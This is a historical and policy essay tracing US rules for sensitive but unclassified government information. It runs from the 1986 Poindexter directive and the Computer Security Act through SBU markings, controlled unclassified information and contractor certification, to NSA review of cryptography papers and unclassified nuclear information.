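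Kammer's agency stood to gain authority and money from H.R. 145, but his reading was close to the text. It is hard to think of useful government data whose loss could not harm some federal interest. He said his bureau and the NSA had "worked well together", and he did not claim that the NSA had mistreated it. He said the bill would remove the potential for future conflict.

### How officials answered

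Latham answered the critics soon after Fountaine's speech. He said that "sensitive" did not create a new category of classification and meant only that the information needed some sort of protection. He added that lawyers had helped to think it through carefully. Francis Sobieszczyk, who headed the scientific and technical information section of a Pentagon research office, went further, saying that the policy affected "only our own databases and communications links".

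A year earlier, in a letter of 25 February 1986 to Don Fuqua, then chairman of the House science committee, Odom had written that each department or agency must decide for itself what was sensitive to its own work. This answered the fear that the NSA would go through civilian files and choose what to restrict.

At the February 1987 hearing, Latham answered the charge of military control by saying that the Systems Security Steering Group, at the top of the structure, consisted entirely of cabinet-level civilians. This was true of its members, but its executive secretary, Odom, was a serving lieutenant general. Latham's description also did not apply to the committee he chaired himself, which by the science committee's count had 12 defense and intelligence agencies and 10 civilian ones.

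Both men argued that H.R. 145 would make the government pay for the same work twice, because the NSA would be developing secure computers for the military while the Bureau of Standards developed them for everyone else. They praised the bureau, but Odom said the bureau would take on "a lot of things we are now doing". This was their best argument, since the NSA had far more people and experience, and a payroll system at the Agriculture Department needs many of the same protections as one at the Pentagon.

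The directive's defenders also had some support in Congress. In October 1986, weeks before Poindexter signed it, the Senate intelligence committee had described federal information security as fragmented and warned that the country could not afford "much more delay". But the committee also accepted that an open society had to share vast amounts of information, even with adversaries. It wanted the government to concentrate on the few areas that required confidentiality, and Poindexter's definition of sensitive information was not limited to those areas.

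### Whose reading did the text support?

The directive's text supports Latham on classification. Poindexter's foreword left document classification to the 1982 executive order, and the directive did not create a fourth level of secrecy. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology was therefore wrong to write that the directive set "new classification criteria". But the suspicion had some basis, because the Defense Department had considered a fourth level a few years earlier. Pentagon sources told the Office of Technology Assessment in May 1987 that the department had wanted it for military operational data and high technology, though not for fundamental research.

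The officials were mostly right about private databases too. The directive did not authorize anyone to inspect LEXIS or choose Mead's customers. Physics Today overstated what the directive allowed when it wrote that the policy would let the NSA and the Defense Department review what went into databases and who could use them.

Sobieszczyk's assurance about "our own databases" was wrong if he meant the Pentagon's, because the directive applied to every executive agency and its contractors. If he meant the whole government's, he was roughly right, but this would have done little to reassure people who relied on Medline, which was a government database.

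Kammer and the other critics read the definition more accurately. It did not limit the category to information that a spy would want, although Latham had assured Congress in 1985 that only national security was at stake. Socolar compared that assurance with the new definition and called the resulting degree of military control "worrisome". After this, the critics had little reason to accept a further assurance that the policy would apply only to the government's own computers.

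The critics must have objected to more than the directive's broad definition of sensitive information, because H.R. 145 also defined it broadly and most of the same witnesses supported that bill. They liked that the bill would put a civilian agency in charge. The critics were reacting to how officials had behaved as much as to what Poindexter had written. The directive did not order the visits to database companies or the Air Force study, but people who knew about them could easily see the directive as the next step.

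The evidence Congress had collected also suggested that the officials were partly worried about the wrong people. In 1985 the General Accounting Office surveyed 25 computer systems at 17 civilian agencies and found all of them vulnerable to fraud, abuse, error and destruction. But a survey by the American Bar Association and Kusserow's studies of computer crime both found that insiders were often responsible. The people convicted in Kusserow's cases tended to be young, and their employers had thought well of them. Limits on who could search a public database would not stop a dishonest clerk, though better supervision and passwords would help.

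### Poindexter's fall and the withdrawal

Poindexter had left the White House by the time of the hearings. He resigned over the Iran-contra affair on 25 November 1986, two weeks after Fountaine's speech. Officials had secretly sold arms to Iran and used some of the proceeds to support rebels in Nicaragua. Frank Carlucci succeeded him as national security adviser in early January 1987. On 26 February, the day Latham and Odom testified, a commission led by former senator John Tower published its findings on the affair. Howard Baker, a former Republican leader of the Senate, became Reagan's chief of staff the next day.

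Accounts of the withdrawal differ by a day because they describe separate events. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology reported that Carlucci rescinded the directive on 16 March 1987, after negotiating with the committees responsible for H.R. 145. According to Physics Today, Baker officially notified Brooks on 17 March, writing that the White House "has moved promptly to rescind the policy directive". Baker was reporting something already done, so 16 March is the better date for the rescission.

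Brooks's subcommittee met again that day. Poindexter invoked his Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate himself, as he had before other committees, so the members did not learn from him why he had widened the category. Carlucci appeared with Malcolm Baldrige, the secretary of commerce, and William Howard Taft IV, the deputy secretary of defense. All three promised to work with Congress on a compromise between H.R. 145 and NSDD-145.

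### The objections and the scandal

The Office of Technology Assessment attributed the directive's withdrawal to public apprehension about how widely the definition might apply. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology wrote more cautiously that the withdrawal resulted "in part" from the opposition. Both had some reason to emphasize the objections, since the Science Committee had held hearings on them and Brooks's committee had requested the Office's study.

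Physics Today gave more weight to the scandal, although its publisher had been among the objectors. It noted that Baker's letter did not mention the opposition from scientists, librarians, civil-liberties groups and companies. The Tower commission had criticized the administration's obsession with secrecy and its poor procedures for hearing challenges to new policies. The magazine concluded that the president's new advisers wanted to distance the White House from another similar fight. It cited no one in the White House for this, but the explanation fits the dates well.

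The objections had been public for months without changing the policy. The IEEE had written to the Air Force in May 1986, but Poindexter issued an even broader policy in October. Latham and Odom were still defending the arrangement on 26 February 1987. Carlucci withdrew the directive less than three weeks later, although the critics had made no decisive new argument in that time. The main changes were the Tower commission's report, Baker's arrival, and the prospect of another hearing, at which Brooks would have both Poindexter and his successor in the room.

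Poindexter's departure does not by itself explain the withdrawal, because the directive stayed in force for about ten weeks after Carlucci took over. Carlucci also ordered a review of Reagan's NSDD-145 but left it in place, along with Latham's committee and the NSA's authority over standards. The White House had many other secret policies, but it gave up the one that scientists, companies and two House committees were attacking, while it was negotiating over a bill that would have taken much more power away from the Pentagon.

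The White House gave up the directive because of the objections, and it did so in March 1987 largely because of the scandal. Carlucci would have had no reason to look at a three-page policy on computer security if nobody had objected to it. But the administration might well have kept the category and narrowed the definition, as it had done with the drafts of NSDD-145, if there had been no scandal. The administration also lost little by withdrawing the directive. Agencies could still protect their computers under NSDD-145, and officials who believed that foreign governments were exploiting American databases had as much reason to believe it as before.

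## What replaced the directive, from the Computer Security Act to today?

The White House had withdrawn the Poindexter directive but kept NSDD-145, so Congress continued work on H.R. 145. The administration now offered to support the bill on conditions, which James Miller, the budget director, set out in a letter to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology on 12 May 1987. He accepted that the National Bureau of Standards could treat the NSA's technical guidelines as advice, and he wanted agencies to be able to ask the president to review the bureau's standards. The House passed the bill on 22 June and the Senate on 21 December. Reagan signed it on 8 January 1988 as the Computer Security Act of 1987.

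### Two definitions of "sensitive"

The act defined "sensitive information" almost as broadly as Poindexter had.

| | Poindexter directive, 1986 | Computer Security Act, 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| What might happen to the information | Disclosure, loss, misuse, alteration or destruction | Loss, misuse, or unauthorized access or modification |
| What this could harm | National security or "other Federal Government interests" | The national interest, the conduct of federal programs, or privacy under the Privacy Act |
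| Who set the security standards | The NSA, under NSDD-145 | The National Bureau of Standards, through the Secretary of Commerce |
| Power to keep information from the public | Not mentioned | Expressly none |

The act's phrase "the conduct of Federal programs" covers nearly everything a civilian agency does. The act also used "the national interest", which the final text of NSDD-145 had replaced with a narrower phrase. The committee claimed only a modest limit, writing in its report that the definition "allows the possibility that some unclassified information may not be sensitive". Its examples of harm included loss of life, theft, invasion of privacy, an unfair commercial advantage, and the loss of advanced technology to a competitor.

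John Richardson of the IEEE had complained about this breadth, but he and the other critics still supported the bill. The text gave them good reasons to, including its change from "disclosure" to "unauthorized access". Under Poindexter's wording, labeling a file sensitive could amount to deciding that outsiders should not read it. The act relied on other rules to determine who could read a file, and covered the harm that could result if someone broke them. Medline could therefore be sensitive and stay open. Anyone was allowed to search it, so no reader's access was unauthorized, but an intruder who changed a drug dose in an abstract would have made an unauthorized modification.

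Under Section 8 of the Computer Security Act, nothing in the act gave an agency authority to withhold information requested under the Freedom of Information Act. Nor did the act authorize any agency to "limit, restrict, regulate, or control" the collection, disclosure, use or sale of privately owned information, public domain information, or information that the law required or allowed agencies to disclose. This applied "regardless of the medium", which met Jack Simpson's complaint about treating databases differently from print. The committee named LEXIS and NEXIS as databases over which the act gave agencies no power. It called the act "strictly neutral" on public disclosure and wrote that it did not intend to authorize "a formal new category of information".

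These limits made a broad definition much less harmful. It might lead an agency to spend too much on passwords and backups, but it gave the agency no new power to close files to readers, which the critics had feared.

But section 8 only described what the act did not authorize. It did not forbid agencies to restrict unclassified information on some other basis, a weakness that mattered later. An agency that had, or believed it had, another legal ground for withholding a record could still call it "sensitive."

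Kenneth Allen of the Information Industry Association told Agres (1988) that the act "doesn't address all of our concerns but it's a tremendous step forward". The article, *Law Sets Up Nonmilitary Data Rules*, wrongly described the law as giving a civilian agency authority over "access to unclassified data". The act covered computer security and left access to other laws, but the mistake shows how easily people confused the two, even in a newspaper for scientists.

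### A civilian agency in charge

Representative Glickman had called "civilian preeminence" the heart of the bill. Under the act, the National Bureau of Standards wrote the security standards for sensitive information in federal computers, including computers that contractors ran for the government. The Secretary of Commerce issued the standards and decided which were compulsory. The bureau had to draw on the NSA's guidelines, but only to the extent it found them suitable. The president could overrule a standard but could not delegate that power. To do so, he had to notify two committees of Congress and publish the decision in the *Federal Register*.

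The act did not cover classified systems or certain military and intelligence systems, such as those that were part of a weapon or handled codes. The NSA remained responsible for these systems. According to the committee, the act cancelled the authority over unclassified systems that NSDD-145 had given to the committee led by the Defense Department.

The banks also got the formal board that Cheryl Helsing had asked for. It had a chairman and twelve members, and the NSA was guaranteed only one seat. Eight of the members came from outside the government, while the committee that carried out NSDD-145 had no outside members.

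Each agency had six months to identify its systems that held sensitive information and a year to write a security plan for each system. It sent copies to the National Bureau of Standards and the NSA for comment, and the Office of Management and Budget could reject a plan. The Congressional Budget Office assumed that agencies would write about 10,000 plans and that about 3 million government and contractor employees would need some training. It estimated that this would cost $20 million to $25 million in 1988. Congress therefore knew that it was applying the word "sensitive" to a large part of the government's computing.

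### The agreement of 1989

The bureau, which became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988, had far fewer computer-security specialists than the NSA and needed its help. In late March 1989 the two agencies signed a memorandum of understanding on working together. The Christian Science Monitor's *Commerce Department to Protect Sensitive Information* (1989) named the signers as Vice Admiral William Studeman, the NSA's director, and Raymond Kammer, NIST's acting director. Kammer had criticized the Poindexter definition before Congress in 1987.

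The memorandum set up a working group of six people, three from each agency. Before NIST publicly disclosed any new technique for protecting sensitive information, the group had to check that it was consistent with national security. If the agencies could not settle a disagreement in 60 days, either could take it to the secretaries of defense and commerce, and from there it could go through the National Security Council to the president. Nobody could act on the matter in the meantime.

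Suppose that NIST wanted to develop a new way of encrypting tax records, and the NSA's three members objected because foreign governments might copy the method. The group would be deadlocked, three votes to three. The memorandum therefore let the NSA hold up work before anyone outside the two agencies knew about it, whereas the act let the president stop a standard only after the Commerce Department had issued it, and required the president to tell Congress.

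In *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*, testimony to a House subcommittee for the General Accounting Office, Socolar (1989) concluded that NIST had apparently granted the NSA "more than the consultative role" that Congress had intended. The agencies' memorandum required NIST to accept the NSA's ratings of secure computers without doing its own evaluation, and it listed research for the NSA to carry out but none for NIST.

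NIST replied that the working group would review only proposals for new research, not finished standards. Socolar thought that even this would let the NSA delay a project that NIST considered worthwhile. But he acknowledged that the memorandum did not legally bind the Secretary of Commerce, who could still exercise firm control. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, was harsher, writing that the memorandum purported to hand NIST's authority back to the NSA. It also wrote that the working group went on to develop the Clipper chip, a controversial government encryption device of the 1990s. If so, the group did much more than review research proposals.

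### The end of NSDD-145

President George H. W. Bush replaced Reagan's 1984 directive, NSDD-145, on 5 July 1990, two and a half years after the Computer Security Act became law. The new directive, National Security Directive 42, was the National Security Council's *National Policy for the Security of National Security Telecommunications and Information Systems* (1990). It rescinded NSDD-145, except for some continuing work on protecting telecommunications.

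The NSA's director could still "review and approve all standards, techniques, systems, and equipment", a power worded almost as it had been in 1984. But it now covered only "national security systems", which the directive defined as those that held classified information or did the military and intelligence work the 1988 act had left out. The directive gave no authority to make policy for any other system, and it dropped the category of "other sensitive" information that had caused the dispute.

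The administration was no more open about its security directives than before. Marc Rotenberg of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility asked for this one in September 1990, and the National Security Council released it in April 1992 with about two paragraphs missing. NIST explained the resulting division of work in a bulletin to other agencies. NIST would help them protect unclassified systems, while the NSA worked under the presidential directive.

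### How the label spread

By the summer of 1990, no presidential directive defined sensitive but unclassified information, and the only statute that defined "sensitive" did not authorize withholding anything. The label spread anyway because each agency wrote its own rules. In 1992, NIST advised agencies that they were responsible for deciding what was sensitive, but that their decisions did not change what they had to release under the Freedom of Information Act. According to Knezo, major agencies nevertheless began to apply the label both to information that was "sensitive" under the 1988 act and to information that was exempt from release.

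In 1995 the State Department replaced its old stamp, "Limited Official Use", with "Sensitive But Unclassified", for information that met the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act or the Privacy Act, such as medical files, visa records and confidential advice. It told its embassies that the label would help keep classified material to a minimum and let them share papers with local employees who could not see classified ones. This intermediate category was sensible, because without it officials might have classified papers that local staff needed for their work. But the department limited access to people with a need to know, the same test that the NSA had borrowed from the rules for classified information in its January 1987 guideline.

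The Agency for International Development went further the same year, telling its staff that the exemption for material protected by another statute "has been interpreted to include" the Computer Security Act. If that were right, an agency could refuse a request merely because a file was sensitive, which Section 8 had explicitly ruled out.

The Energy Department was still using Poindexter's definition in December 1995, more than eight years after the White House withdrew the directive under pressure from Congress. The department, which ran some of the country's largest laboratories, repeated his wording almost exactly in its security glossary, including the long list of civilian subjects.

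The Navy concluded in 1995 that all the unclassified information on its computers was sensitive. It cited the nature of its mission, the connections between its systems, and "data aggregation issues", which is the mosaic argument applied without limit. Later documents for Navy contractors described essentially all business within the federal government as sensitive but unclassified (SBU). In 2002 the Interior Department, which manages parks and public land, declared all its unclassified systems SBU.

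These decisions made some sense for computer security, because protecting every machine to the same standard may be cheaper than sorting the files on each one. But under the Navy's standard, a lunch menu had the same status as a list of ships due for repair. A label that applies to everything doesn't help an employee decide whether a particular paper can go to a journalist, a contractor or a foreign colleague.

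### The counts and complaints of the 1990s

The Joint Security Commission, which reported to the secretary of defense and the director of central intelligence in 1994, wanted more protection for unclassified information. It estimated that as much as 75 percent of all government-held information might be sensitive and unclassified. It was concerned with systems such as air traffic control, Social Security and the power grid, along with private ones such as banks and telephone networks. These systems need protection, mostly against failure and tampering, but the estimate also shows how broad the term was.

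Later that year, the Security Policy Board led a failed attempt to write a common policy. The defense and intelligence agencies controlled the board, which dealt mostly with classified information. Civilian agencies and industry resisted for much the same reason they had resisted NSDD-145.

In 1997 a commission on government secrecy led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan counted at least 52 different markings on unclassified information, about 40 of them used by agencies that could also classify information. The commission found that "virtually any agency employee" could decide what to mark and that nobody oversaw the decisions. Donald Latham had promised in 1986 that "sensitive" would not become a new level of classification. Officially it had not, but employees sometimes mistook the markings for a fourth level and handled the papers as if they were classified.

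The incentives favored marking papers as sensitive but unclassified (SBU). An employee lost nothing by marking a harmless paper but might lose a job by releasing a harmful one. Classifying information required written authority, and the information had to fit a listed subject. Someone using an SBU stamp usually faced neither limit, and a reader who disagreed had no office to appeal to. The people this hurt, such as researchers and local officials, often never learned that the paper existed.

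Security officers had their own reasons to dislike the label. A commission of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organization, examined the Energy Department's laboratories and reported in April 2002 that the department's definition was "so broad as to be unusable". Security staff could not write clear standards for such a broad category, and scientists feared breaking unclear rules. The department tended to apply measures like those for classified information, for example when it reviewed presentations or checked foreign visitors. The commission recommended dropping the label but keeping an unclassified category, between classified and publicly releasable information, with administrative controls based on existing law.

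### The memorandum of March 2002

The government moved toward tighter control of information after the attacks of September 2001. On 19 March 2002 the White House chief of staff, Andrew Card, gave agencies 90 days to review how they protected information on weapons of mass destruction and other material that could threaten public safety. The guidance attached to his memorandum, *Action to Safeguard Information Regarding Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Card, 2002), divided the information into groups.

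Agencies were to keep classified information on such weapons classified. They were also to classify or reclassify any other information that could reasonably help someone develop or use these weapons, unless the government had properly released it. The guidance did not define the remaining group, "sensitive but unclassified information related to America's homeland security". Agencies were to consider the need to protect this information case by case, together with the benefits of exchanging scientific and technical information, and to give full consideration to every exemption when someone requested such a record.

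The memorandum thus moved the most dangerous information from the middle category into classification, where officials had criteria and procedures. Everything that seemed worrying but did not meet those criteria stayed in the middle category.

For the remaining information, the guidance recommended two exemptions in particular. One protects business information, including reports that companies gave the government about their own plants. The other covers an agency's "internal personnel rules and practices". The Justice Department read this second exemption broadly enough to protect assessments of weak points in dams, pipelines and similar sites. Such assessments can help an attacker, but they are hard to describe as personnel rules. In 2011 the Supreme Court rejected the broad reading in *Milner v. Department of the Navy*, a case about maps of explosives stores, and limited the exemption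 to personnel matters. Agencies that had relied on the broad reading since 2002 then needed another legal basis for withholding these records.

The attorney general, John Ashcroft, had already made it easier for agencies to refuse requests for records in October 2001. The previous policy encouraged agencies to release records, even exempt ones, unless they could foresee harm. Ashcroft promised to defend any refusal that had a "sound legal basis". The House Committee on Government Reform rejected his standard in reports in 2002 and 2003 and told agencies to withhold records only when they could foresee harm. However, it could not make the Justice Department change its policy.

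By October 2002, according to Nextgov's *'Sensitive' label strikes nerve* (2002), agencies had removed thousands of documents from their websites and others from library shelves. Librarians had feared in 1986 that the government would restrict already public material in this way.

### The Academies' objection

On 18 October 2002 Bruce Alberts, president of the National Academy of Sciences, published a joint statement with his counterparts for engineering and medicine, William Wulf and Harvey Fineberg. In the text, reprinted as Energy Daily's *Science and Security in an Age of Terrorism* (2002), they accepted that the country needed some restrictions but objected to "poorly defined categories" that gave no precise guidance on what to restrict. They wrote that vague criteria created deep uncertainty among officials as well as scientists, and that the inevitable effect was "to stifle scientific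 creativity and to weaken national security".

"Inevitable" is too strong, and the statement included no examples. But the Energy Department's experience that year supports the part about uncertainty, and it came from people who wanted effective security.

The presidents asked the government to reaffirm NSDD-189 and to build "high fences around narrow areas". They wanted agencies to decide on restrictions at the start of a research program instead of interrupting it later. They also asked scientists to say whether any unclassified research should now be classified, a question that university researchers had usually preferred to avoid. Their position was close to the Corson panel's, but they did not propose a gray area.

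In practice, the National Academy of Sciences was finding it hard to avoid a middle ground of restricted but unclassified information. That autumn it removed an appendix on the vulnerability of American crops from a published report, after the Agriculture Department had reviewed it. People who wanted the appendix had to apply in writing, and staff then telephoned to ask who they were and why they needed it. Officials and animal and plant scientists could get it, but journalists and the general public could not. The restriction was narrow, though, and the reason for it was known.

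John Marburger, the president's science adviser, had told the House Science Committee on 10 October that the new homeland security label would apply to intelligence, law-enforcement and public-health information that the government did not normally release. He said that it would not necessarily include research results, which gave universities some comfort but did not rule out applying the label to their research.

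A month later Congress passed the Homeland Security Act, which required the president to set procedures for identifying and sharing homeland security information that was "sensitive but unclassified", but did not define the phrase. The act was partly meant to get more information to state and local officials, who might sign nondisclosure agreements. A fire chief planning for an attack on a refinery, for example, needed to see papers that the public could not, but the many incompatible labels made it hard to find out what the rules were.

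Many different labels remained in use. In 2005, a survey by the advocacy coalition OpenTheGovernment.org, cited by the legal research website LLRX, listed 50 designations, and the coalition acknowledged that the list was incomplete. This does not necessarily show a small decline from the 52 counted in 1997, because different people made the two counts.

### Controlled unclassified information

In the 1990s the Defense Department used the term "controlled unclassified information" (CUI) as a heading for its own assorted labels. In May 2008 President George W. Bush adopted it for terrorism-related information that agencies needed to share. President Obama extended it to the whole executive branch with Executive Order 13556, signed on 4 November 2010. By then officials had found more than 100 markings in use. The order described the agencies' practices as an "inefficient, confusing patchwork"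 that restricted information unnecessarily and hindered sharing.

Obama's order changed the test for entering the category. Under Poindexter's definition, officials asked whether harm to some federal interest was possible, and it nearly always was. The order counts information as CUI only if a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits controls on that kind of information.

The National Archives runs the system and keeps a public registry of the permitted categories, with the legal authority for each. The registry has about 125 categories in 20 groups. Some came up in the disputes of the 1980s, such as export-controlled data, tax returns and unclassified nuclear information. Others protect the locations of archaeological sites or the identities of people in witness protection. Comparing this number with Moynihan's smaller count of markings is misleading, because most of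 the old markings came with their own handling rules. Most CUI follows one basic set of rules, and an agency applies different ones only where the underlying law requires them.

The CUI rules also tell officials to leave information out of the category if there is "significant doubt" about whether it belongs, whereas the 1982 classification order had told them to protect doubtful information until someone decided whether to classify it. A document's CUI status has no bearing on whether the law requires its release, a principle carried over from section 8 of the Computer Security Act.

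The detailed rule, 32 CFR Part 2002, took effect on 14 November 2016, six years after the order. It lets people see CUI if doing so serves a "lawful government purpose", a looser test than need to know. Authorized holders of CUI can challenge a marking they believe is wrong. Members of the public cannot use that procedure and still have to request the record under the Freedom of Information Act.

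The CUI rules distinguish among the items that the Poindexter definition grouped together. A tax return is CUI because tax law makes it confidential, and the contractor's test results for a missile fin are CUI if export controls cover them. A crop forecast can qualify until the Agriculture Department publishes it, because a federal criminal law forbids officials to leak crop figures. The abstract of a published physics paper does not qualify. An agency would still protect the published forecast and the abstract against tampering, but under ordinary computer-security rules and without a label that suggests secrecy.

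Requiring each category to rest on a law, regulation or government-wide policy is a real improvement on SBU, but the boundary is only as clear as the laws behind it. Where a statute is vague, as export law has often been, the category is vague in the same places. The executive branch can also write a government-wide policy without Congress. An agency that wants a new category can issue a regulation to support it, though it will usually have to publish the proposal and take comments first, which is far more public review than Poindexter's directive received.

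### CUI in practice

The rules were slow to reach offices. The Defense Department, the largest user, issued its main instruction in March 2020, almost ten years after Obama's order. The instruction forbids staff to use CUI to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, a safeguard the Poindexter directive lacked. In June 2023 the department's inspector general reported that its components had not overseen the program effectively. Documents lacked required markings, and some staff and contractors had not completed their training.

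Missing marks matter most to contractors, who have to protect CUI on their own computers. A Defense Department contract clause gave them until the end of 2017 to meet a NIST standard with 110 requirements, including encryption, activity logs and a second proof of identity at login. A machine shop that makes brackets for a fighter aircraft has to meet them if its drawings are CUI. If the drawings arrive unmarked, the owner must either guess whether they are CUI or protect everything, as the Navy did in 1995, but at the shop's own expense.

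For years contractors mostly vouched for themselves. The Defense Department then created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification to check their claims. The program's rule took effect in December 2024, and the department began putting the requirement into new contracts on 10 November 2025. In the first year most firms could still assess themselves. The next phase, scheduled for 10 November 2026, requires an assessment by an outside company for many contracts that involve CUI. In January 2025 the inspector general found that the department was not effectively carrying out its process for approving those companies.

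The department estimated that an outside assessment and the yearly statements that go with it would cost a small firm about $105,000 over three years and a larger one about $118,000. It left out the cost of meeting the 110 requirements, reasoning that contractors had been obliged to meet them since 2017. That makes legal sense, but a small firm that had never fully complied now has to pay for both. Because the two estimates are close, the assessment is also a much greater burden for a firm with 20 employees than for one with 20,000.

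Universities face the same rules when they accept such contracts. In 2024 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit accusing Georgia Tech of failing to protect a laboratory's computers as its defense contracts required and of giving the government a false security score. Georgia Tech replied that the government had told it the research needed no cybersecurity restrictions and had publicized the findings. It settled in September 2025 for $875,000 without admitting liability. The settlement did not decide whether the rules had applied to the laboratory's work. Under NSDD-189, that sort of question was supposed to be resolved before a project began.

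Contractors for civilian agencies have had less uniform duties. In January 2025 the government proposed a rule that would extend CUI requirements to contracts across the executive branch. Contractors would have to report a suspected breach within eight hours. Before work started, agencies would have to state on a standard form which CUI a contract involved, which would address the machine shop's problem.

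The National Security Council's staff began reviewing Obama's order on controlled unclassified information and the order on classification in 2022, but President Biden left office without replacing either. Each new contract rule makes replacement more expensive, since thousands of firms have now bought equipment, trained staff and paid assessors to protect information under this label.

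## When has a middle category for research held, and when has it failed?

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) mostly covers records that the government or its contractors already hold. Research findings are harder to restrict because someone outside the government may discover them first and because scientists expect to publish. Officials have tried anyway. In the early 1980s, the NSA began reviewing cryptography papers before publication, and Congress created a legal category for some unclassified nuclear information. In 2011, a federal advisory board asked two journals to leave details out of papers on bird flu.

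### Voluntary review of cryptography papers

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, the engineers' society, warning that publishing papers on cryptography might break the rules on arms exports. Meyer worked for the NSA but gave only his home address. Bobby Inman, who had just become the agency's director, denied that it was trying to suppress research. Wallerstein (1982) reports in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, an appendix to the Corson panel's report, that Inman cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

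Martin Hellman of Stanford was one of the researchers affected. He and Whitfield Diffie had recently published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate privately without first sharing a secret key. The NSA regarded the technique as classified, although it accepted that the two men had worked it out without classified material. Stanford's lawyer thought Hellman could legally present his group's newer work at a symposium that October. According to Corrigan-Gibbs's (2014) history of the dispute, the lawyer promised to defend Hellman but warned that the university could not go to jail for him. Hellman gave the talk, and the government took no action.

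The NSA had more success at first with patent law. In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, not to disclose his own encryption device. He could face two years in prison if he did. The office did not give him a reason or tell him how to appeal. He and his university protested publicly, and the office lifted the order that June.

An NSA panel offered Inman three choices: do nothing, seek a new law, or persuade companies and academics to cooperate. He first sought a law. According to an internal NSA history that Corrigan-Gibbs quotes, the proposal was "dead on arrival" because Congress and the Carter administration wanted less Pentagon control over trade and research. Its failure left Inman to seek voluntary cooperation.

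In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, formed a group of nine to design a system for reviewing manuscripts. It included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. The group considered compulsory review but rejected it, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the NSA needed. Instead, it proposed a system that was voluntary at every stage for authors and publishers. Authors would send manuscripts to the NSA when they sent them to a journal. The agency could ask for changes, deletions or a delay, and would explain its reasons as far as it could. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.

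Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. He thought a voluntary system could become the first step to a compulsory one, and he doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems.

The NSA objected to few papers. Wallerstein counted about 46 submissions by 1982, two of which raised concerns that the agency and the authors resolved. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that by 1984 the NSA had received about 200 papers and challenged nine, of which authors modified six and withdrew three. The rate of objection was between 4 and 5 percent both times. Landau's *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* put the total number of submissions at more than 500 by January 1988, when the NSA no longer gave exact figures. In 1989 a spokeswoman said that the agency approved about 93 percent of papers.

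Wallerstein thought cryptography was unusually well suited to this kind of review. It had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA understood the subject because it used cryptography itself, and papers that could interfere with its work were rare. In most other fields, officials would find it much harder to tell which papers mattered.

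The NSA still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through, and that journals' reviewers would be reading each manuscript while the agency was considering it. It had already missed one blockbuster at the funding stage, when it approved a grant application from Ronald Rivest of MIT. Rivest used the money to help develop RSA, the best-known public-key system. According to the internal history, his wording "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat".

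### How the review faded

It isn't clear when the review ended. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that researchers used it for about a decade before it "fell apart" because uses for cryptography had multiplied. But USACM (1994), the public policy committee of a professional society for computing, wrote that the experiment, planned for two years, was still running after fourteen. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) also described it as still in effect, though it relied on USACM's report. The most likely explanation is that nobody formally ended the program and it gradually stopped mattering.

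Its limits were already visible in 1989. Ralph Merkle, a former student of Hellman's then at Xerox, had written a paper on fast encryption in software. Xerox gave the paper to officials while seeking a license to export a program. Company executives said the NSA then asked them not to publish the paper, but the agency said it had no record of reviewing it.

A colleague whom Merkle had asked to read the paper gave a copy to John Gilmore, a computer consultant, who sent it to more than 8,000 computer sites around the world. Gilmore wrote in his announcement, *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available* (1989), that the NSA had threatened to stop buying from Xerox. Xerox told Markoff that its decision had nothing to do with NSA pressure (*Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*, 1989). Merkle disagreed with what Gilmore had done.

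The case shows how little the NSA could do once a copy reached someone who opposed the restriction. Gilmore had broken no criminal law and had no business with the agency to lose. Because the export license was also involved, the failure can't be attributed to voluntary review alone.

In its report, USACM found no long-term chilling effect on research, which is consistent with the low number of objections. But Susan Landau helped write the report, and it cites her earlier article, so the two favorable accounts are not independent. Davida told Markoff in 1989 that the NSA had "bullied the academic community". The counts cannot settle this disagreement because they leave out papers that people decided not to write or submit.

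The review's benefit to security is also doubtful. Inman later said foreign users had adopted strong encryption more slowly than he had feared, even though good systems were available. Looking back, he would have been more interested in how quickly researchers could provide systems to protect American companies and the government.

### Unclassified nuclear information

The Energy Department's category, unclassified controlled nuclear information (UCNI), has lasted much longer. Congress created it in 1981 by adding Section 148 to the Atomic Energy Act. The secretary of energy may restrict such information only if its release could reasonably be expected to have "a significant adverse effect" on public health and safety or on national security. That harm must result from a significant increase in the likelihood of illegal weapons production, or of theft, diversion or sabotage of nuclear materials,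 equipment or facilities.

This is much stricter than Poindexter's test, and Section 148 also covers only three subjects within the department's defense programs: the design of nuclear facilities, the security measures that protect facilities and materials, and certain weapons information that the department has declassified. For example, the patrol schedule at a plant that stores plutonium would qualify, because a thief could use it to avoid the guards. The department's rules exclude basic scientific information.

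Congress also set civil penalties, originally up to $100,000 per violation, and a willful violation can be a crime. In return, the law requires the secretary to apply the minimum restrictions necessary, justify them in quarterly reports that anyone can request, and accept review by the courts. Because a statute protects the information, the department can also refuse Freedom of Information Act requests for it.

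Universities, librarians and state officials objected to the Energy Department's first proposed rules for Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information (UCNI) in 1983, and the department revised them before issuing a final version in 1985. In 1987 Congress gave the Defense Department a similar power over its own nuclear information. UCNI is now one of the categories in the Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) registry.

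UCNI has therefore met most of the standard for stability. It has kept the same subject and test for more than forty years, and it has not expanded to cover the Energy Department's other unclassified files, which the department labeled under Poindexter's definition. But an agency has little reason to give up a power that is easy to keep, so UCNI's survival alone is not evidence that it has prevented any thefts.

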